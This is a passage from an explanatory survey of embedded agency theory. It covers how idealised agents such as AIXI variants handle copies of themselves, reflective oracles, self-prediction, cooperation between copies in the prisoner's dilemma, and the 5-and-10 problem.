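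Once the automaton starts running, the boundary between the block and the rest of the grid may quickly blur or disappear, and the heart may move away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring therefore describe the later strings $\pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ as a window onto the part of the world that the utility function reads. The window can be as large as the entire grid.

A boundary made of particular cells would help little, as gliders show. A glider consists of five live cells, and after four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The rule produces this movement by switching cells on and off, without moving any of them, and after enough steps the glider shares no cells with its starting position. Ordinary movement in this world is therefore a series of small cut-and-paste operations, so an agent cannot move without being erased in one place and rebuilt in another.

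The utility function has to pick out the agent instead, and different functions do this in different ways. In an example that is not from the paper, a run lasts ten equally weighted steps. The agent can build a copy of itself in a distant part of the grid, whose heart beats from step 3 onwards. Gliders destroy the original after step 4 and never reach the copy.

| What the utility function counts | Value without a copy | Value with a copy |
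|---|---|---|
| A heart in the original place | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| At least one heart anywhere | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| The number of hearts, as a share of a maximum of two | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first function ignores the copy, like a static slot-centred agent. The second ignores how many copies there are, much as the selfish agent of infra-Bayesian physicalism does. The third adds up the copies and stays within the allowed range only because of the maximum. Since $u$ can depend on the whole past, it could also follow a single line of descent from the first heart, but its author would then have to specify which copy to follow at every split.

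So this theory permits every kind of relocation but doesn't represent any of them. A copy is a second region of the world that contains the same bits, and nothing in the formula marks it as part of the agent's future. Orseau and Ring ask who the agent is, and whether its identity lies in the initial program, the utility function or the time weights, but leave the question open. The copy sets and value functions of 2014 made that question precise again, but only for much simpler worlds.

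The formula also no longer includes self-locating belief. In the multi-slot framework, the agent has to estimate which slot it is in because it calculates the value of its actions from its own point of view. Here the value is calculated from the point of view of the programmers, who choose one program for all the copies that will ever run. In the absent-minded driver's problem, with the payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, they would choose a program that continues with probability 2/3, assuming that the exits look alike and the world supplies random bits. They would not have to decide whether a copy at an exit should hold a thirder's beliefs or a double halfer's.

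This is an advantage for the programmers, but it gives the running agent no guidance on what to expect. Wyeth and Hutter think the theory seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring concede that people lack insight into $\rho$, the universe, and that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

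### Why each copy's hypotheses must include the other

Other researchers keep actions and observations but remove a different part of the separation between agent and environment. They want the agent to be able to predict agents like itself, including its own copies.

When two copies interact, what each of them observes depends on what the other does. Each has to predict a program that is trying to predict it. AIXI fails here because of the grain-of-truth problem: it gives no weight to a world that contains a second AIXI. Adding the missing hypothesis does not fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why with a game for two players:

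1. Each player has a list of policies that the other might follow, and works out its own best policy against that list.
2. Player 1's best policy turns out not to be on player 2's list, so we add it.
3. This changes player 2's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from player 1's list.
4. Adding that policy changes player 1's best policy, and so on.

The only way out is a list that already contains the best responses to itself.

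If a Bayesian learner gives the true world a positive weight $w$, its predictions about the entire future converge to the truth, even if the world contains other agents that are still learning. The expected total of its prediction errors, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. For example, if the true world has a weight of $2^{-50}$, the expected total is at most 50 bits, however long the learner runs. This guarantee does not apply if the true world has zero weight.

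### Reflective oracles

An oracle like the one that runs Orseau's agents would let AIXI predict computable worlds. But predicting a world that contained AIXI and its oracle would require a stronger oracle, and predicting a world that contained the stronger oracle would require one stronger still. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a single *reflective oracle* that answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number $p$.

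A reflective oracle answers whether a machine outputs 1 with probability above $p$, even if that machine can query the oracle. It avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so the answer would be false in both cases. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where either answer is allowed. Game theory similarly lets two players randomise when each wants to outguess the other.

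*Reflective AIXI* gives weight to every environment that a machine with a reflective oracle can generate. It is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. In *A formal solution to the grain of truth problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's behaviour, although it cannot compute how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a strong point in favour of reflective AIXI, because it implies an approximation that can be interrupted at any time, which nobody has shown for AIXI itself. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program.

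An agent called *Self-AIXI* is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its later actions from its earlier ones, and at each step takes the action that looks best if those predictions hold. Over time it learns to predict its own improvements, and under further conditions it comes to plan as well as AIXI does. One condition is that the policies it considers must include its true policy. The inventors of Self-AIXI left open how to arrange this, and Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor used the same reflective oracle to do it in 2025.

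These models again merely permit relocation. An environment can move an agent as part of its hidden state, and two players can have the same program. But the number of players is fixed, each has its own channel, and no event turns one player into two. A natural next step would be to let machines with a reflective oracle generate multi-slot environments, which could remove the need for Orseau's ban on interaction. The agent would then have the right hypotheses about its world, but it would still need a rule for estimating which slot it was in and for deciding which of its copies to plan for, because giving weight to the true world doesn't determine which agent in that world it is.

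### Treating actions as something to predict

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way of putting AIXI into its own world. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that receive its actions and return observations. The hypotheses of their variant, *joint AIXI*, are programs that produce the whole history, so that the same rules must account for the actions and the observations. Joint AIXI then predicts the next observation with

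$$\xi(o_t \mid h_{\prec t}a_t) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h_{\prec t}a_t)\;\nu(o_t \mid h_{\prec t}a_t)$$

where the weight $w_\nu(h_{\prec t}a_t)$ of each program depends on how well it predicted everything so far, including the action just taken. If one program gave that action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the first gains on the second by a factor of nine before any observation arrives. For AIXI, an action is something to choose and carries no information about the world.

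None of the programs that joint AIXI considers as hypotheses produces joint AIXI's own actions, because the agent is harder to compute than any of them. The usual guarantees therefore don't apply, so Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Their test uses a very simple world, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as a reward. A person would see the pattern within a few rounds, and AIXI's predictor learns it whatever the actions are. But an earlier theorem implies that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns it reliably. At infinitely many steps, its probability for the correct digit is below 1 by at least some fixed amount, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks to zero.

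Like AIXI, joint AIXI uses probabilities that may add up to less than 1. Rescaling them at every step to add up to exactly 1 makes the predictor's probability for the correct observation approach 1 in any deterministic environment that never stops. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

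Together, the two theorems show why prediction fails in the test world, although the paper does not spell this out. Rescaling repairs the predictions, so the probability of the wrong digit must shrink towards zero relative to that of the right one. The unrescaled predictor therefore fails because it keeps giving too much weight to the possibility that no digit comes at all. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the chance of death. On their reading, joint AIXI learns the rule but keeps overestimating its chance of dying in a harmless world. Rescaling corrects this by making the agent certain that another observation will always follow, which is a poor assumption for an agent that its environment can delete.

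The negative result may matter less than it seems, because the harmful sequence of actions is not computable and joint AIXI might never choose it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would behave well if it chose its own actions in a reasonable world. They also mention a third predictor, which takes its hypotheses from joint AIXI but judges each one only by how well it predicted the observations. This predictor gives the observations at least as much probability, up to a constant factor, as either AIXI's predictor or joint AIXI's.

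### What happens when an agent meets its copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also lets an agent predict its own actions, and it ensures that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which combines an environment with the agent's own policy. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs on what it did and what it saw. If the true universe has positive weight, the agent's predictions of its own behaviour converge to what it does. This agent has to learn the time consistency that Orseau built into his value functions.

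The paper gives two ways of including the true universe, using either reflective oracles or a new device called the *reflective universal inductor*. The inductor reports the probability that a universal mixture gives to the next bit, where the mixture averages over programs that can themselves call the inductor. The two methods differ in how they handle a program that runs forever without producing its next output. A reflective oracle may assign the missing probability to either possible output, so an agent that relies on it always expects to observe something. The inductor leaves that probability unassigned, so an agent that uses it can allow for the possibility of its own death. However, all agents that use the inductor must share the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

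Beliefs that link an agent's own policy to its environment matter most when the environment contains a copy of the agent. In the paper's main example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that takes the other's choice as given should defect, because this gains 1 whatever the other does. An agent that knows it faces an exact copy should expect the copy to make the same choice, so it should cooperate and get 2 rather than 1.

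In one version, two copies play round after round, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are copies. Each begins with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's program as an independent draw from its prior over programs. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a program drawn from this prior would defect $k$ times in a row against an opponent that also defects. After $k$ rounds in which both have defected, the belief that the opponent is a copy is

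$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

If the opponent is a copy, cooperating gains 1. If it isn't, cooperating loses 1. The agent therefore cooperates once this belief exceeds one half. As an illustration, suppose $m_k$ is 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 after the first three rounds and then falls towards 0.1, because a tenth of the prior's weight belongs to programs that would go on defecting for ever:

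| Rounds of mutual defection | Belief in a copy if $\alpha$ = 20% | Belief in a copy if $\alpha$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 54% | 20% |
| No limit | (cooperates from round 4) | 34% |

The first pair defects three times and then cooperates forever, while the second pair always defects. The agents in the second pair are exact copies and have matched each other's moves a million times, yet each still believes that the other is probably a different program that always defects, and nothing they observe contradicts this. The paper calls both outcomes *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which every agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens.

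*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents. But this seems to count the shorter description twice. A world with a copy is far more probable than a world with any *particular* different opponent, but there are many possible opponents, and their weights add up. The hypothesis that the other player is someone else is therefore about as simple as the hypothesis that it is a copy. The value of $\alpha$ then depends on a few bits, which a different choice of universal computer could change. Copies that learn in this way may cooperate or defect for ever because of an arbitrary detail of their prior, like the one that determined the weights in UDASSA.

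The argument for linking the two policies at all is stronger. Suppose an agent's program has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and $\alpha$ is 20%. In a world with a copy, the agent's total prediction error is at most 40 bits if it treats its own policy and its opponent's as unrelated, and at most about 22 bits if it allows for copies. These are only upper limits, and the paper gives a case in which linked and unlinked beliefs make identical predictions. But it also proves that linked beliefs never predict worse on average, when the average is weighted by those beliefs. The paper also shows that every Solomonoff prior over universes contains links between an agent and its environment, so this approach can't avoid them. The links can also be useful after a relocation. Two copies that have seen different screens no longer act identically, but each can still use its own program to help predict the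 other.

The framework can represent copies of an agent, but not the process of copying one. It describes each agent's history as a single unbroken sequence and treats any copy as another player with its own sequence. If the environment split an agent in two, each successor could keep learning as long as some program on its list generated its history. Before the split, however, the agent's probability of seeing red would depend on the length of the programs that follow the copy with the red screen, as it does in UDASSA.

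### Actions that the agent knows it will not take

An agent that predicts its own actions also has trouble comparing them, and the problem gets worse as its predictions improve. The agent has to consider what would follow from each action, but if it is certain that it won't take one of them, conditioning on that action means dividing by its probability, which is zero.

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent looks for a proof of what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. An agent of this kind always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, because it can prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be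 true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, any statement that provably has this property has a proof, so the agent finds one and takes the $5.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids dividing by zero by requiring the agent to give every action some probability after every history. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will compare actions sensibly. Suppose an agent chooses once between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and has two hypotheses. In the first, which has a weight of 99%, both bills are real and the agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the $10. In the second, which has a weight of 1%, the $10 bill is worthless and the agent is sure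 to take it. Taking the $10 would be strong evidence for the second hypothesis, raising its weight to about 99%. The agent therefore values the $10 bill at about 10 cents and takes the $5. An agent that did not treat its own action as evidence would value the $10 bill at $9.90.

If the choice came up again, having taken the $5 would rule out the second hypothesis. But the prior could contain hypotheses that are harder to rule out, which correctly predict the agent's usual behaviour and predict disaster the first time it does anything else. Hypotheses like these trapped the learning version of Orseau's static agent in its habits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, there are beliefs under which the agent would follow exactly that policy, however bad it is. Following the policy never gives the agent evidence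 that those beliefs are wrong.

Ordinary AIXI can fall into similar traps, and the paper suggests that beliefs linking actions to the world could make them worse. The usual remedy is to explore. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Versions of AIXI that explore in this way can eventually act optimally in any environment they consider possible. But random exploration can leave an agent permanently unable to affect anything, in which case every policy counts as optimal.
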